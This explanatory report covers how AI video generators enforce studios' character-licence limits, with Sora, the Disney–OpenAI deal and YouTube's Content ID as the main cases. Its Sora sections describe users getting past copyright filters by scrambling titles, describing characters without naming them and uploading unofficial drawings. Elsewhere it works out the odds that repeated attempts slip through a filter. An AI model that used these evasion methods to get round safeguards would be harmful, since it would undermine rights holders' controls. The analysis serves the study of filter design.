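# Enforcing Licence Limits on AI-Generated Video of Licensed Characters

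## What a licence limit asks of a video generator

An AI video generator turns a written request, or prompt, into a short clip, often with sound. Developers train these programs on very large collections of images and video, so many of them can draw famous film and cartoon characters whose owners never agreed to it. In *OpenAI and Disney just ended the ‘war’ between AI and Hollywood* (Roytburg, 2025), the copyright scholar Matthew Sag says a developer can either filter prompts and outputs strictly enough that Darth Vader never appears by accident, or make a deal with the owner for permission to show him.

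A video generator still needs filters after its developer licenses a studio's characters, because the studio usually wants a say in what those characters do. When Disney licensed more than 200 characters to OpenAI's video generator Sora in December 2025, the two companies agreed on a "voluminous brand appendix" of unwelcome uses, according to Axios's *Disney comes to Sora* (2025). Each such rule is a licence limit, which sets out what a character may not do, say or appear beside. Whether a developer can enforce these limits over millions of prompts depends on how the generator works and where in the process checks are possible.

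### From prompt to clip

Most current video generators are diffusion models. In training, the developer adds noise to real video until nothing recognisable remains, and the model learns to predict the noise. Generation runs the other way. Retta (2026), in *How does AI video generation work?*, a guide from the video company Runway, divides it into five stages:

1. A text encoder converts the prompt into numbers that represent its subject, setting, lighting and motion.
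2. The generator starts from random noise, much like television static.
3. It removes a little of the noise at a time, over dozens of steps, and the encoded prompt steers every step.
4. Transformer layers, which relate each part of the clip to the others, keep a face or an object the same from frame to frame.
5. A decoder converts the result from a compressed numerical form, the latent space, into ordinary frames.

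Newer models generate the sound together with the picture. *LTX-2* (HaCohen, Brazowski and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model with 14 billion parameters for the picture and 5 billion for the audio. The two parts exchange information throughout, so lips match words and a falling object makes its noise at the right moment.

An ordinary image classifier cannot check a video against a licence limit until the decoder runs, because there are no finished frames to inspect before then. A generator may also accept more than text. *Seedance 2.0* (2026), ByteDance's report on its own generator, lists up to nine images, three video clips and three audio clips as reference material for a single output of 4 to 15 seconds. A user can upload a drawing of a character and ask for "this figure" to do something, without naming the character in the prompt.

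### Where a developer can intervene

A developer can leave a subject out of the training data, though *CGCE* (2025), a paper on removing unwanted subjects from image and video models, describes this as expensive, impractical for every new subject and liable to lower quality overall. After training, the developer can alter the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. One way is concept erasure, which aims to stop the model from producing a given subject. Neither method suits a licence limit well. The developer has paid for Darth Vader to appear, so removing him would defeat the purpose of the licence, and removing sword fights would remove them for every other character and every user.

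Most enforcement therefore happens in checks around the model. A prompt filter examines the request before generation, so a refusal saves the computing time needed to make the clip. An output filter examines the finished clip before the user receives it. OpenAI uses both. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes how its current image generator uses a language model to refuse some requests outright, then a second model to check text and uploaded images together, then a check of the finished picture. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for video, with checks on frames, scene descriptions and transcripts of the audio. Sora has been unavailable since April 26, 2026, according to a notice on its launch post, OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025).

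The output check takes more computation for video than for stills. At 24 frames a second, a fifteen-second clip has 360 frames. The compact image classifier in *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) takes about 164 milliseconds per picture, or roughly a minute for all 360 in sequence. A developer can run checks in parallel or sample the frames, but a sample can miss an act that lasts a quarter of a second. Frames that are each harmless on their own can also add up to a forbidden scene.

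The last opportunity to enforce a licence limit comes after publication. OpenAI scanned everything in Sora's public feed and added human review for the most serious harms. Fingerprint matching, which YouTube's Content ID uses to compare uploads with reference files, offers little help here because a newly generated clip copies no reference file. Review after publication also can't undo views or downloads that have already happened.

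### Two conditions at once

A licence limit is a joint condition. A clip *v* breaks the limits if, for at least one licensed character *c*:

*c* appears in *v* **and** *v* shows something on the forbidden list for *c*.

The identity check determines whether *c* appears, and the context check determines whether what the clip shows is on the list. Two simpler rules look similar but behave quite differently, as three invented clips show.

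| Invented clip | Ban on the character | Ban on the scene for everyone | Licence limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A licensed cartoon mouse flies a kite | Blocks | Allows | Allows |
| An ordinary man drinks whisky in a bar | Allows | Blocks | Allows |
| The cartoon mouse drinks whisky in a bar | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |

Both simpler rules catch the clip that the studio cares about, at the price of one that it has no quarrel with.

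Existing filters mostly follow the simpler rules. *InGuard* (2026), a study of filters for image generators, treats five characters in its test set as controlled, including Elsa and SpongeBob SquarePants. It counts a prompt that names one of them as a violation and uses prompts with other characters to measure wrongful blocks. Google Cloud's codes for refused requests list "Third-party content" and "Violence" as separate reasons. Blocking a character's identity altogether can also stop a use that somebody has paid for. On Google's developer forum, a builder of a video service complained in a post titled *Licensed celebrity likeness blocked by "prominent individuals" filter* that the filter stopped clips of an artist who had signed a licence. This is a single unverified post about a real person, but a blanket block on a cartoon character would have the same effect.

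A developer could make a reasonable start by combining an existing character detector with an existing violence detector and blocking whatever sets off both, but this would not establish who is doing what. If the mouse drinks lemonade while a man at the next table drinks whisky, the clip breaks a rule against *appearing beside* alcohol but not one against *drinking* it. Lists also differ between studios and change over time.

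Song and colleagues tested whether filters can follow changing rules. Their benchmark pairs 265 still images with different written policies, chosen so that nearly every image is acceptable under one policy and forbidden under another. A filter scores only when it judges the image correctly under both. Six specialised safety filters scored between 1.6 and 10.5 out of 100. Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, the best of the general-purpose models, reached 50.6, and the team's own classifier, trained for this task, reached 72.1. Brand and intellectual-property rules were among the harder categories. The study leaves out video and audio, so its results offer little evidence about how filters handle scenes that only make sense over several seconds.

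### A parody, a villain and a lookalike

Suppose a user asks for the cartoon mouse in a mock 1950s cigarette advertisement, coughing through the slogan. If the studio's list includes "no tobacco", the clip breaks the rule and a filter only needs to detect the cigarette. If the list includes "nothing that promotes tobacco", the filter has to recognise the parody. A sincere advertisement and a parody might have identical frames, with the difference lying in tone and in what the audience already knows. American fair-use doctrine protects some parodies, but a licence is a contract between studio and developer, and the developer may have promised to block clips that a court would let the user make. OpenAI acknowledged the more general problem for Sora, that some misuse depends on context and takes additional information to judge.

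Limits on violence are hard to set for villains. Darth Vader, whom *Disney Teams Up With OpenAI* names among the characters in the Sora licence, strangles and cuts down people in the original films. A rule against all violence would block much of what fans would want from him, while having no rule would let users show him shooting people in a supermarket. A studio presumably wants something in between, perhaps fantasy combat in a fantasy setting, and a stricter limit for Cinderella. The context check therefore has to grade violence by degree and setting, separately for each character. It also has to cover sound. Axios reported that the Disney agreement excluded the voices of Disney's performers, so a video of a masked villain could break its terms by using the film actor's voice. A transcript would not reveal this because it records only words.

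A licence limit also has to cover prompts that describe a character without naming it. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026), a study from Sony, tested fourteen image generators in March 2026 with 1,809 prompts about 201 characters, celebrities and logos. Three of the generators refused about 80% of the prompts that gave a name. When the prompts only described the subject's appearance, the fourteen refused 7–8% on average, and 27–28% of these prompts produced an image with recognisable intellectual property in it, according to an automatic detector. The 27–28% figure is rough, because the detector was right on only 67.7% of the team's labelled test images and tended to report characters that were not there. Still, the gap between the refusal rates suggests that many of these guardrails depend heavily on the name.

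If the generator fails to recognise a licensed character, the context check never applies the studio's list. The generator still blocks scenes it refuses to everybody, such as sexual ones, but it lets through scenes that are fine for any other character, like the drink in the bar. This can happen even when the user isn't trying to evade the limit. Hoag and colleagues built their description-only prompts partly to model people who stumble on a protected character without meaning to. Somebody also has to decide how closely a mouse in red shorts must resemble Mickey to count as Mickey, and a lower threshold blocks more ordinary mice.

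### Counting the errors

Three measures describe how well a filter does:

- Recall = prohibited clips blocked ÷ all prohibited clips
- False-positive rate = permitted clips blocked ÷ all permitted clips
- Precision = prohibited clips blocked ÷ all clips blocked

Recall and the false-positive rate depend on the filter and the kind of material it checks. Precision also depends on how common prohibited clips are, and clips that break licence limits are probably rare.

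A hypothetical service produces 1,000,000 clips a day, of which 100,000 show licensed characters and 1,000 of those break the licence limits. If the identity check works perfectly, the filter has to judge only the 100,000. With 95% recall, it blocks 950 prohibited clips and misses 50. With a 1% false-positive rate, it also blocks 990 of the 99,000 permitted clips. Its precision is 950 ÷ (950 + 990), or about 49%, so slightly more than half of the clips it blocks are permitted.

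| Invented filter, 95% recall | Prohibited clips blocked | Permitted clips blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% false positives, licensed characters only | 950 | 990 | about 49% |
| 0.1% false positives, licensed characters only | 950 | 99 | about 91% |
| 1% false positives, all 1,000,000 clips | 950 | 9,990 | about 9% |

The last row shows the value of a dependable identity check, which leaves alone the 900,000 clips with no licensed character in them. But a real identity check also makes mistakes. If it finds 95% of the licensed characters, the context check recognises 95% of the forbidden scenes, and the errors are unrelated, joint recall drops to about 90% and the misses rise from 50 a day to about 98.

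The invented rates are close to published ones. For Sora 2, OpenAI reported recall between 95.1% and 99.7% across six categories of harmful content, with false-positive rates between 0.9% and 5.4%. Violence had 95.1% recall and 3% false positives. In the example, those two rates would produce 2,970 wrongful blocks a day and a precision of about 24%. The false-positive rate may well be lower in daily use, because OpenAI built the test from adversarial prompts, and harmless clips in such a test are probably closer to breaking the rules than ordinary clips are. None of the six categories covered licensed characters.

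A developer can usually reduce wrongful blocks by raising the threshold at which the filter acts, but the filter will then miss more violations. Fifty misses a day is about 18,000 a year, and a studio may take a single widely shared violation more seriously than thousands of annoyed users.

### Repeated attempts

Recall is measured per clip, but a determined user can make many clips. If each attempt has a 5% chance of getting through, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is about 51% for 14 attempts and about 90% for 45.

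Attempts may not be independent, so repeated tries can succeed more or less often than independence would predict. If a prompt filter always gives the same text the same answer, repeating a prompt does not improve its chance of passing. In the extreme case, where 5% of prompts always pass and the rest never do, a user who repeats one prompt fourteen times has the same 5% chance of success as one who tries it once. An output filter, however, checks a slightly different clip each time, because each run starts from new noise. Users who reword their prompts after each refusal may do better on the tenth try than on the first, and can post the successful wording for others to copy. Developers can respond by watching for strings of refusals and suspending the accounts responsible.

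The same caution applies to stacking filters, because they may miss some of the same images. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives results for 685 images that broke its rules, all from prompts the company designed to cause trouble. The prompt layer caught 77.2% of them and the image layer 87.3%. If the two layers had failed independently, about 2.9% of the images (20) would have escaped both, but 3.9% (27) did. In the model's slower "thinking" mode the figures were closer, with 12.0% expected and 12.5% observed. One plausible reason for the gap is that a prompt disguised well enough to pass the text check tends to produce an image whose violation is also hard to spot.

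## Sora and the Disney licence

OpenAI released its video generator Sora 2 on September 30, 2025, with an iPhone app that showed users' clips in a feed much like TikTok's. At first, users could put many famous cartoon characters into almost any scene. OpenAI restricted this within days, and in December it agreed with Disney to offer more than 200 characters under conditions. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora. No developer seems to have come closer to enforcing licence limits on prompts from the general public, but users probably never got access to the licensed characters.

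### The opt-out at launch

A few days before the launch, OpenAI told studios that Sora could show their characters unless they objected, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Stresses Hollywood’s Uneasy Alliance With AI*, which drew on Wall Street Journal reporting. Owners had no blanket opt-out and had to request a block on each character or flag individual videos, according to *OpenAI’s “Sora” Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate* (2025). A studio with a large catalogue therefore had to make many requests, and it could flag a video only after someone had found it.

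404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails* describes early user clips of SpongeBob SquarePants in a Nazi uniform and of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, throwing Pikachus on a grill. 404 Media's *OpenAI Can’t Fix Sora’s Copyright Infringement Problem* describes another in which Pikachu shoplifts from a pharmacy. OpenAI's extremism rules apply to everybody, so a general filter might have stopped the SpongeBob clip. Shoplifting is common in comedy, so stopping the shoplifting clip without blocking other sketches would require a licence limit.

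Some characters were already unavailable. Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute opened the app to a feed full of Nintendo, *South Park* and *Star Wars* characters, but when he asked for Batman at a baseball game with the Joker pitching, the app rejected the request because of its similarity to third-party content. Character-by-character opt-outs could explain the difference if Batman's owner had objected early, though OpenAI may have had other reasons.

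Piracy Monitor's *Warned against uncontrolled infringement* records that OpenAI's chief executive published a reply to rightsholders' complaints on October 3. In *Sora update #1*, Altman promised owners more detailed control, closer to the opt-in rule that Sora already applied to real people's faces. He wrote that many owners wanted to specify how their characters could be used, "including not at all", and that OpenAI would try sharing revenue with those who allowed their characters to be used. He also conceded that some clips that should be blocked would get through.

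The post covered both whether a character could appear in a video and what it could do there. Within about a day, OpenAI had changed its filters to control which characters could appear, but limits on what they could do had to wait until an owner was willing to license a character.

### Dracula refused, *Animal Crossing* let through

Users noticed the new refusals that Saturday. When a reporter for 404 Media asked for Dracula hanging out in Paris, the app displayed a notice about "similarity to third-party content". It also refused Steamboat Willie and Winnie the Pooh. Bram Stoker published *Dracula* in 1897, so anybody may use the character, and refusing the name alone was over-blocking. Mickey Mouse is a harder case because US copyright has expired on the 1928 cartoon *Steamboat Willie* but not on later versions of Mickey. A filter that allows only the 1928 version has to tell one drawing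 of the mouse from another. Refusing all versions is cheaper for a developer, since a disappointed user costs it less than a lawsuit from a studio.

It is hard to say how often this happened. Almost 300 people had replied to a Reddit thread about the change, and one of them said 90% of requests were flagged, according to a longer copy of the article on Poliverso. That figure is poor evidence of a false-positive rate, because people join such a thread when their prompts fail, and many had presumably asked for characters that OpenAI meant to block.

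Users could still generate protected characters in the meantime. 404 Media tried the prompt "Animal Crossing gameplay", which Sora blocked, and then asked for the title screen and gameplay of a 2017 game called "crossing aminal". Sora produced an accurate copy of Nintendo's *Animal Crossing: New Leaf*. Prompts that named the cartoon *American Dad* also failed, but a description of a father with a blue suit and a big chin, plus a grey alien, produced what looked like a clip from the show, with recognisable voices. Creative Bloq noted similar workarounds, with users changing characters' names or supplying unofficial images.

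Scrambling a game's title in the prompt can get past a list of blocked names, but it shouldn't get past a check on the finished frames, which still show the same game. So for these clips the output filter either did not look for similarity or failed to find it. 404 Media suspected that OpenAI relied heavily on keywords, but said it did not know how the system worked. The Sora 2 system card gives this suspicion some support, since it lists blocklists among the things OpenAI adjusted after testers attacked the system.

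A filter that relies on names would wrongly refuse Dracula, whom nobody owns, and wrongly allow the copyrighted cartoon father in the *American Dad* prompt. Adjusting the threshold would not help much, since a looser setting would let in Pikachu along with Dracula, and a stricter one would still have no name to catch in the *American Dad* prompt. Hoag and colleagues later measured the same dependence on names in image generators. The 404 Media test is much smaller, a handful of prompts that a journalist picked because they worked, so it proves that the gap existed but not how large it was.

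404 Media argues that OpenAI could close the gap completely only by removing the material from the training data and retraining the model, which would not work for a character that a studio has licensed.

### Rules for a person's likeness

Sora had one feature that worked a little like a licence limit, but for real people. Users could record a short clip of their own face and voice, which OpenAI called a cameo and later a character, and let others put it in videos. According to Creative Bloq, Bill Peebles, OpenAI's head of Sora, said that the owner of a cameo could add written rules, such as a ban on videos with political commentary or on saying a certain word. OpenAI's launch guidance gives the example of a request to always wear a fedora. By March 2026 OpenAI also offered a stricter setting that limited major changes to a person's appearance and kept them out of embarrassing situations.

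Cameo rules, like a studio's, govern how one identity can be used in particular contexts. Checking identity is easier with cameos because a user selects a friend's cameo, so the system knows whose rules apply before it generates anything. A developer could also list Elsa in a menu and attach rules to her entry, but users could still describe a blonde ice queen without selecting her.

Users could also police their own likeness by hand. They could see every video containing their cameo, including other people's drafts, and delete any of them. Someone who appears in twenty clips can watch them all, but Disney could not watch every clip of Mickey Mouse. It is also unclear how well the written rules worked, since OpenAI's system card gives no figure for how often Sora followed them.

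Protection was less consistent for people who had not made a cameo. Sora was supposed to refuse prompts for public figures, but AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted clips of Martin Luther King Jr., Michael Jackson and Mister Rogers only after their estates and an actors' union protested.

### The filters and their published scores

OpenAI described its checks in the system card it published on launch day. Classifiers, models trained to sort material into categories, examine the prompt and any image that comes with it. Models also check the finished video's frames, sound transcript and scene description. One is a reasoning model that takes in both pictures and text, which OpenAI trained specifically to apply its content policies. Another looks for sexual material involving children. OpenAI applied tighter thresholds to users it believed were under 18 and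 to anything in the public feed.

The reasoning model judges a video against a written policy, so in principle a developer could enforce licence limits by giving it Disney's rules for Elsa when Elsa appears and different ones for Deadpool. It is unclear whether the model would follow them reliably. The models that Song and colleagues tested on still pictures did badly when the policy changed from one case to the next, and OpenAI reported no test of this kind for Sora.

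At launch, OpenAI also did not let users turn one video into another, and it restricted uploads of videos and of photorealistic people. These restrictions do not mention drawings, which fits Creative Bloq's account of users getting around the filters with unofficial pictures.

To measure its filters, OpenAI collected thousands of prompts from testers who were trying to make Sora break its rules. It ran the prompts through a "helpful-only" version of the model, which attempts whatever the user asks, and graded the resulting videos. It then applied its production filters to the videos and counted how many forbidden ones the filters blocked and how many permitted ones they let through.

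| Category | Forbidden videos blocked | Permitted videos wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content without a real person's likeness | 96.04% | 3.80% |
| Sexual content with a real person's likeness | 98.40% | 2.40% |
| Self-harm | 99.70% | 5.40% |
| Violence and gore | 95.10% | 3.00% |
| Political persuasion | 95.52% | 1.33% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 0.89% |

OpenAI published the share of permitted videos that passed, and the second column here shows the remainder, which were wrongly blocked. Self-harm has the fewest misses and the most wrongful blocks, about one permitted video in 19, as would be expected from a deliberately cautious threshold. Violence has the most misses and a middling rate of wrongful blocks, so it may be harder to judge. That is a problem for a studio licensing superheroes, because its rules on violence would have to draw finer distinctions than OpenAI's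 general one.

OpenAI published the card before it introduced the October blocks, so the scores cannot show how well the similarity filter worked, let alone a filter that allows Pikachu to surf but not to steal. The scores also cover only the output check. They overstate misses, because the prompt filter would have stopped some of these requests earlier, and understate over-blocking, because they leave out wrongful refusals at the prompt. If most of October's complaints came from refused prompts, this test would not have counted those refusals.

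OpenAI also chose the prompts, wrote the rules and organised the grading. Its testers could include only tricks they had thought of by September, whereas Sora's users kept inventing new ones and sharing them on Reddit. The card does not give the number of videos in each category, so 99.70% might mean three misses in 1,000 videos or one in 333, and the smaller sample would make the estimate less certain.

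Sora reached a million downloads in five days, according to the campaign group Ekō, which also found that teenagers could still come across harmful material after OpenAI had tightened its moderation. Campaign groups look for failures, so Ekō's findings can't be used to check OpenAI's percentages. But with that many users, a filter that misses 3% to 5% of forbidden videos from hostile prompts will still let many through.

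OpenAI has since reported results in a form that would suit a studio better. For its current image generator, it ran prompts meant to produce forbidden images and recorded the outcome of each. With one version of the model, 77.0% of the prompts gave a harmless image, the filters blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% resulted in the user seeing a forbidden image. With another version, 1.41% did. A studio could ask for the same count on prompts that try to break its own rules, since it mostly cares how many forbidden images get through, whichever layer was supposed to stop them.

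### What the companies announced and what reporters added

Disney and OpenAI announced their agreement on December 11, 2025, in nearly identical statements. Disney said that for three years users would be able to generate short videos in Sora, and still images in ChatGPT, with more than 200 of its animated, masked and creature characters, including those of Marvel, Pixar and *Star Wars*. The licence also covered the characters' costumes, props, vehicles and settings, but not performers' likenesses or voices. Disney would show a selection of the videos on Disney+ and invest $1 billion in OpenAI.

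The companies made general promises about control. OpenAI committed to age-appropriate policies and "other reasonable controls", and both companies committed to preventing illegal or harmful content and respecting the rights of content owners. Neither text mentions a list of forbidden uses or a body to oversee them. Both state that the deal still depended on definitive agreements, board approvals and closing conditions, and Disney listed failure to reach those agreements as a risk.

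Axios' *Walt Disney to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, license characters for Sora* reports that the joint steering committee would monitor what users made for violations of the brand appendix. It gives no source for this, but it attributes a related claim, that Disney would own certain rights in the videos, to an unnamed person familiar with the agreement. It adds that the controls mattered to Disney because AI platforms used by children had misused its characters before.

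*Disney Teams Up With OpenAI*, citing the New York Times, lists a few concrete limits: no sex, drugs or alcohol, and no interaction with characters that other companies own. According to Fortune (2025), Bob Iger, then Disney's chief executive, told CNBC that OpenAI was putting guardrails around the use of the characters and that consumers had nothing to worry about.

Disney controlled the licence partly through its choice of characters. Darth Vader and the Stormtroopers wear masks, and Groot is a talking tree, so a video of them need not show an actor's face. For Han Solo, Leia and Thor, whom film audiences associate with particular actors, Disney licensed only "animated or illustrated versions". In Disney's *Q1 FY26 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), Iger told investors in February that the licence covered about 250 characters, without human voices or faces.

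### Which limits a machine could test

Because the appendix isn't public, only the limits that the companies or reporters have described can be sorted. They range from a rule that any program can apply to rules that two Disney employees might interpret differently.

| Reported limit | What a program has to establish | How hard that is |
|---|---|---|
| No video over 30 seconds | The length of the file | Trivial |
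| Only characters on the licensed list | Who is in the video | Fairly easy if the prompt gives a name, much harder from a description |
| No sex, drugs or alcohol | Whether certain acts or objects appear | Easiest for nudity, harder for a drink in a cup |
| No performer's face | Whether a drawn face resembles a real one | Feasible with reference photographs, unclear at the margin |
| No performer's voice | Whether a voice resembles a recording | Feasible with reference recordings, impossible from a transcript |
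| No interaction with other companies' characters | Whether somebody else's character is present and involved | Hard, because there is no complete list |
| Other associations Disney doesn't want | Whether a scene suits the character | A matter of judgement |

Alcohol would often be easy to detect, since a detector can learn what a beer bottle looks like, but a potion or a goblet at a banquet in the Beast's castle is less clear. The licensed characters also include Deadpool, whose films are full of drink, drugs and gore. Applying the rule to him without exception would make him tamer than he is in cinemas. An exception would require a separate rule for him, and the filter would have to identify him with certainty.

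The rule on faces is hard to apply to those illustrated versions. An illustrated Han Solo still looks something like Harrison Ford. A user could ask for the illustrated Solo with realistic skin and soft film lighting, then for a bit more realism, and at some point the drawing would become a likeness. A face-matching program returns a similarity score, and the two companies would have to agree on the cut-off. Voices raise the same difficulty. The *American Dad* clip had recognisable voices, which shows that a generator can reproduce a performance nobody asked for by name.

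To fully enforce the limit on interaction with other companies' characters, a filter would need to recognise every protected character, whereas finding the licensed characters takes pictures of only about 250. OpenAI could catch most attempts by listing the few hundred characters from other companies that users request most. It would also have to decide what counts as interaction, for instance whether a Pikachu poster on Mickey's bedroom wall does.

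Brand rules can also seem strange to outsiders. Disney required that its princesses never look at one another when they appeared together on merchandise, according to TheWrap's *RIP Sora*. Nothing suggests that this rule was in the appendix. A program could check it reasonably well in a still picture by estimating where each face is pointing. In a video of two princesses talking, the rule would forbid nearly everything a user might want.

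The steering committee would presumably have handled the cases that machines could not settle, but it could not have watched every video. The hypothetical service in the previous section has 100,000 videos of licensed characters a day. At 30 seconds each, they would take about 833 hours to watch, or an eight-hour day for 104 people. If the filter removes 950 of the 1,000 violations along with 990 permitted videos, 50 violations remain among 98,060 videos. A reviewer who watches 960 of these at random in an eight-hour day would find a violation about once every two days.

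Random viewing would be a reasonable way to estimate how much the filter misses, if the committee did it for months. It would be a poor way to find the videos that embarrass Disney, and the committee would do better to check user reports and the videos spreading fastest. Sora's downloads carried a moving watermark and its files carried origin data, which would have helped trace a video that turned up elsewhere, but only after people had seen it. The selection for Disney+ was safer because a person would approve each video before the audience saw it.

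### The closure

On February 2, 2026, Iger told investors that Disney and OpenAI were still working through the technical details. He would not give a launch date, but guessed that Sora videos would reach Disney+ sometime in the 2026 fiscal year. Staff from the two companies were still meeting to work on those details on the evening of Monday, March 23. According to Reuters' *OpenAI drops AI video tool Sora, startling Disney, sources say* (2026), the Disney team learned half an hour after the meeting that OpenAI was dropping Sora. OpenAI told the public the next day. It had published its updated guide to Sora's safeguards the day before the public announcement.

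The licensed characters do not appear to have reached users before then. BriefsFinance (2026) states that the partnership never produced anything fans could use. The other reports are consistent with this but focus on the money. Reuters' sources said the deal never closed and no money changed hands.

It is a little less certain whether anyone signed the definitive agreements, because companies can sign a contract months before closing it. But Cartoon Brew's *OpenAI Shutters GenAI Video Platform Sora, Derailing Its $1B Disney Partnership* calls the deal "still-unfinalized" at the time of Sora's closure, and the law firm Hughes Hubbard (2026) likewise describes it as never finalized. Neither company seems to have announced a signing. Iger's remark in February that Disney was "getting paid" for the licence suggests that they had signed, but he may have been describing terms agreed in outline.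 Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reports that the payment was to be entirely in stock warrants.

There is therefore no enforcement record. Nobody outside the two companies knows how many prompts would have broken the appendix, how many of those OpenAI's filters would have caught, or how many harmless prompts they would have refused. The October blocks are the closest evidence, but they tested a simpler rule, a ban on characters.

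Reuters' sources attributed the closure to the computing power that Sora used and to OpenAI's wish to concentrate on coding tools and business customers before a stock-market listing, so it is not evidence that enforcement had failed either. Disney may have been less enthusiastic than the announcement suggested. People close to the company told TheWrap that letting fans generate videos never fitted with its protectiveness about its characters. Had the service opened, a licensor that protective would probably not have accepted 95% recall as a success.

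### Licences after Sora

Disney's next two deals rely less on filters. In August 2026 it agreed with TikTok to let creators make short videos with its characters, using a library that includes hundreds of its films and shows. CBS News' *Disney deal with TikTok will let people use Marvel, Pixar, Star Wars* reports that a pilot would come first and that the videos would run on TikTok and in a Disney+ feed.

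The creators start from scenes that Disney has already made and approved, so Mickey does what he did in the film unless someone also runs the footage through a generator. This controls most of what the character does but little of the surrounding context, since a creator can still cut from Cinderella's ball to a drinking game. Because the clips come from existing footage, fingerprint matching could identify their source, which it could not do for Sora's new videos.

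The arrangement with Adobe, announced in November 2026, instead limits who can use the models. Lang (2026) reports in *Disney, Adobe Partner On AI Tools To Automate Concept Art* that Adobe will build models trained on Disney's own material for use inside Disney. Walt Disney Imagineering, which designs the theme parks, already uses them to turn staff drawings into finished concept art. An employee can still type something unsuitable, but the result goes to a colleague rather than a public feed, and Disney can discipline the employee. Lionsgate made a similar choice in 2024, when Runway adapted its video model to Lionsgate's films so that the studio's filmmakers could generate new imagery.

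These deals may partly reflect what was on offer after OpenAI left the market, and they do not prove that Disney has given up on open prompts. In a statement on the closure quoted by AP, Disney promised to keep working with AI platforms on new ways to reach fans. It has since hired as its chief technology officer the former head of Character.AI, a chatbot company to which it had sent a cease-and-desist letter the year before. As of early December 2026, however, neither Disney nor any other major studio appears to license its characters for videos that the public can generate from open prompts.

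## Content ID on YouTube

Sora closed before it was clear how well a developer could enforce an owner's rules on videos made by the public. YouTube has done something similar since 2007 with Content ID, a program that compares uploaded videos with copyright owners' files and follows the owner's instructions when it finds a match. This is simpler than enforcing a licence limit because the program only has to find a piece of a particular film or song, whatever else the video shows. Content ID is also well funded, as YouTube puts its spending on copyright tools at hundreds of millions of dollars.

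### From reference file to claim

A rights owner first sends YouTube a reference file, which is a copy of the film, episode or recording, along with a title, ownership details and an instruction for dealing with matches. Google counted more than 80 million of these files in 2018. YouTube converts each one into a fingerprint, a compact signature of its sound or picture, and looks for the same signature in uploaded videos. It says little about its exact method, but a typical audio fingerprint records which frequencies are loudest at each moment and the gaps between those peaks. Compression and background chatter leave most of the peaks in place, so a song playing behind someone's holiday footage still matches.

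Content ID can detect a particular sound recording, or particular footage even after some common alterations such as mirroring. It can also detect a melody in someone else's performance. Google gives the example of two teenage sisters who posted their own version of Beyoncé's "Pretty Hurts". The song's publisher could claim the video even though it used nothing from Beyoncé's recording.

The program treats everything in a reference file as the property of whoever sent it, so YouTube restricts what a file may contain. YouTube's *Content eligible for Content ID* requires the sender to hold exclusive rights, which excludes public-domain recordings and music the sender has merely licensed. The material also has to be distinctive, so karaoke versions, sound-alike recordings and stock sound effects don't qualify. Compilations don't qualify either, because each file should represent one work. Companies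 that sell background music to many film-makers have to review each match by hand before claiming it.

Few copyright owners can use Content ID. YouTube limits access to those with exclusive rights to a substantial body of material that people often upload, according to its *How Content ID works*. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, which summarises YouTube's latest transparency report, says 7,626 owners had access last year and 4,454 used it. Those who used it accounted for 99.48% of all copyright actions on the site. Owners without access can request removals through a web form or use a simpler matching tool.

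When the program finds a match, it places a claim on the video and applies the owner's choice:

- **Monetise:** the video stays up and carries advertisements, with the revenue going to the owner, who sometimes shares it with the uploader.
- **Track:** the video stays up and the owner sees its viewing figures.
- **Block:** nobody can watch the video.

The choice can vary by country. A distributor that holds only the French rights to a film could block copies only in France. According to YouTube, owners can also set conditions for a claim based on the type of match (sound, picture or both), how much of the upload matches, and how much of the reference file appears in it. A record label might ignore uploads that use less than thirty seconds of a song, or send them to its own staff for review.

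YouTube blocks any Short (a vertical video) of one to three minutes that has a claim on it, even if the copyright owner chose only to track the video, according to YouTube's *Learn about copyright claims*.

Between July and December 2023, Content ID made 99.63% of claims automatically, and copyright owners made the rest by hand. Uploaders disputed 0.42% of the automatic claims and 0.97% of the manual ones. YouTube interprets the lower rate as a sign that its automatic matching is well tuned. That may be right, but the manual cases are probably harder, because owners mostly claim material that Content ID missed.

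### The claimant as judge

An uploader can often see a claim before publishing, because YouTube checks the file during the upload. The uploader can then cut or mute the claimed part, accept the claim or dispute it. According to YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim*, a dispute is valid if the uploader has the necessary rights, relies on an exception such as fair use, or believes that Content ID made a mistake.

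The claimant, not YouTube, decides the dispute. YouTube says that it doesn't know who has licensed what and can't rule on fair use. The claimant has 30 days to release the claim, reinstate it or ask YouTube to remove the video. If the claimant does nothing, the claim lapses.

An uploader who loses a dispute can appeal, but the same claimant decides the appeal and has seven days to do so. The claimant can no longer simply reinstate the claim and must either release it or file a formal removal request under copyright law. If the request is valid, YouTube takes the video down and gives the channel a copyright strike. The claimant can also schedule the removal for seven days later, which lets the uploader avoid the strike by withdrawing the appeal in that time.

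After a removal, the uploader can file a counter notification, a legal request to restore the video. If the claimant doesn't show within ten business days that it has gone to court, YouTube restores the video. According to YouTube's *Appeal a Content ID claim*, some uploaders can go straight to the appeal if a claim has blocked their video.

If an uploader goes through every step and the claimant always takes the full time allowed, the process lasts about seven weeks, or three with the shortcut. YouTube has published the number of cases at each stage for the second half of 2023.

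| Stage | Who decides, and how long they have | Cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The program, in nearly all cases | 1,016,137,305 | Uploaders challenged 0.42% |
| Dispute | Claimant, 30 days | 4,180,335 | Uploaders won 66.4% |
| Appeal | Claimant, 7 days | 179,008 | Uploaders won 54.3% |
| Removal after a failed appeal | YouTube checks that the request is valid | 13,486 | Channel gets a strike |
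| Counter notification | Claimant, 10 business days to go to court | 2,996 | Fewer than 1% led to a lawsuit |

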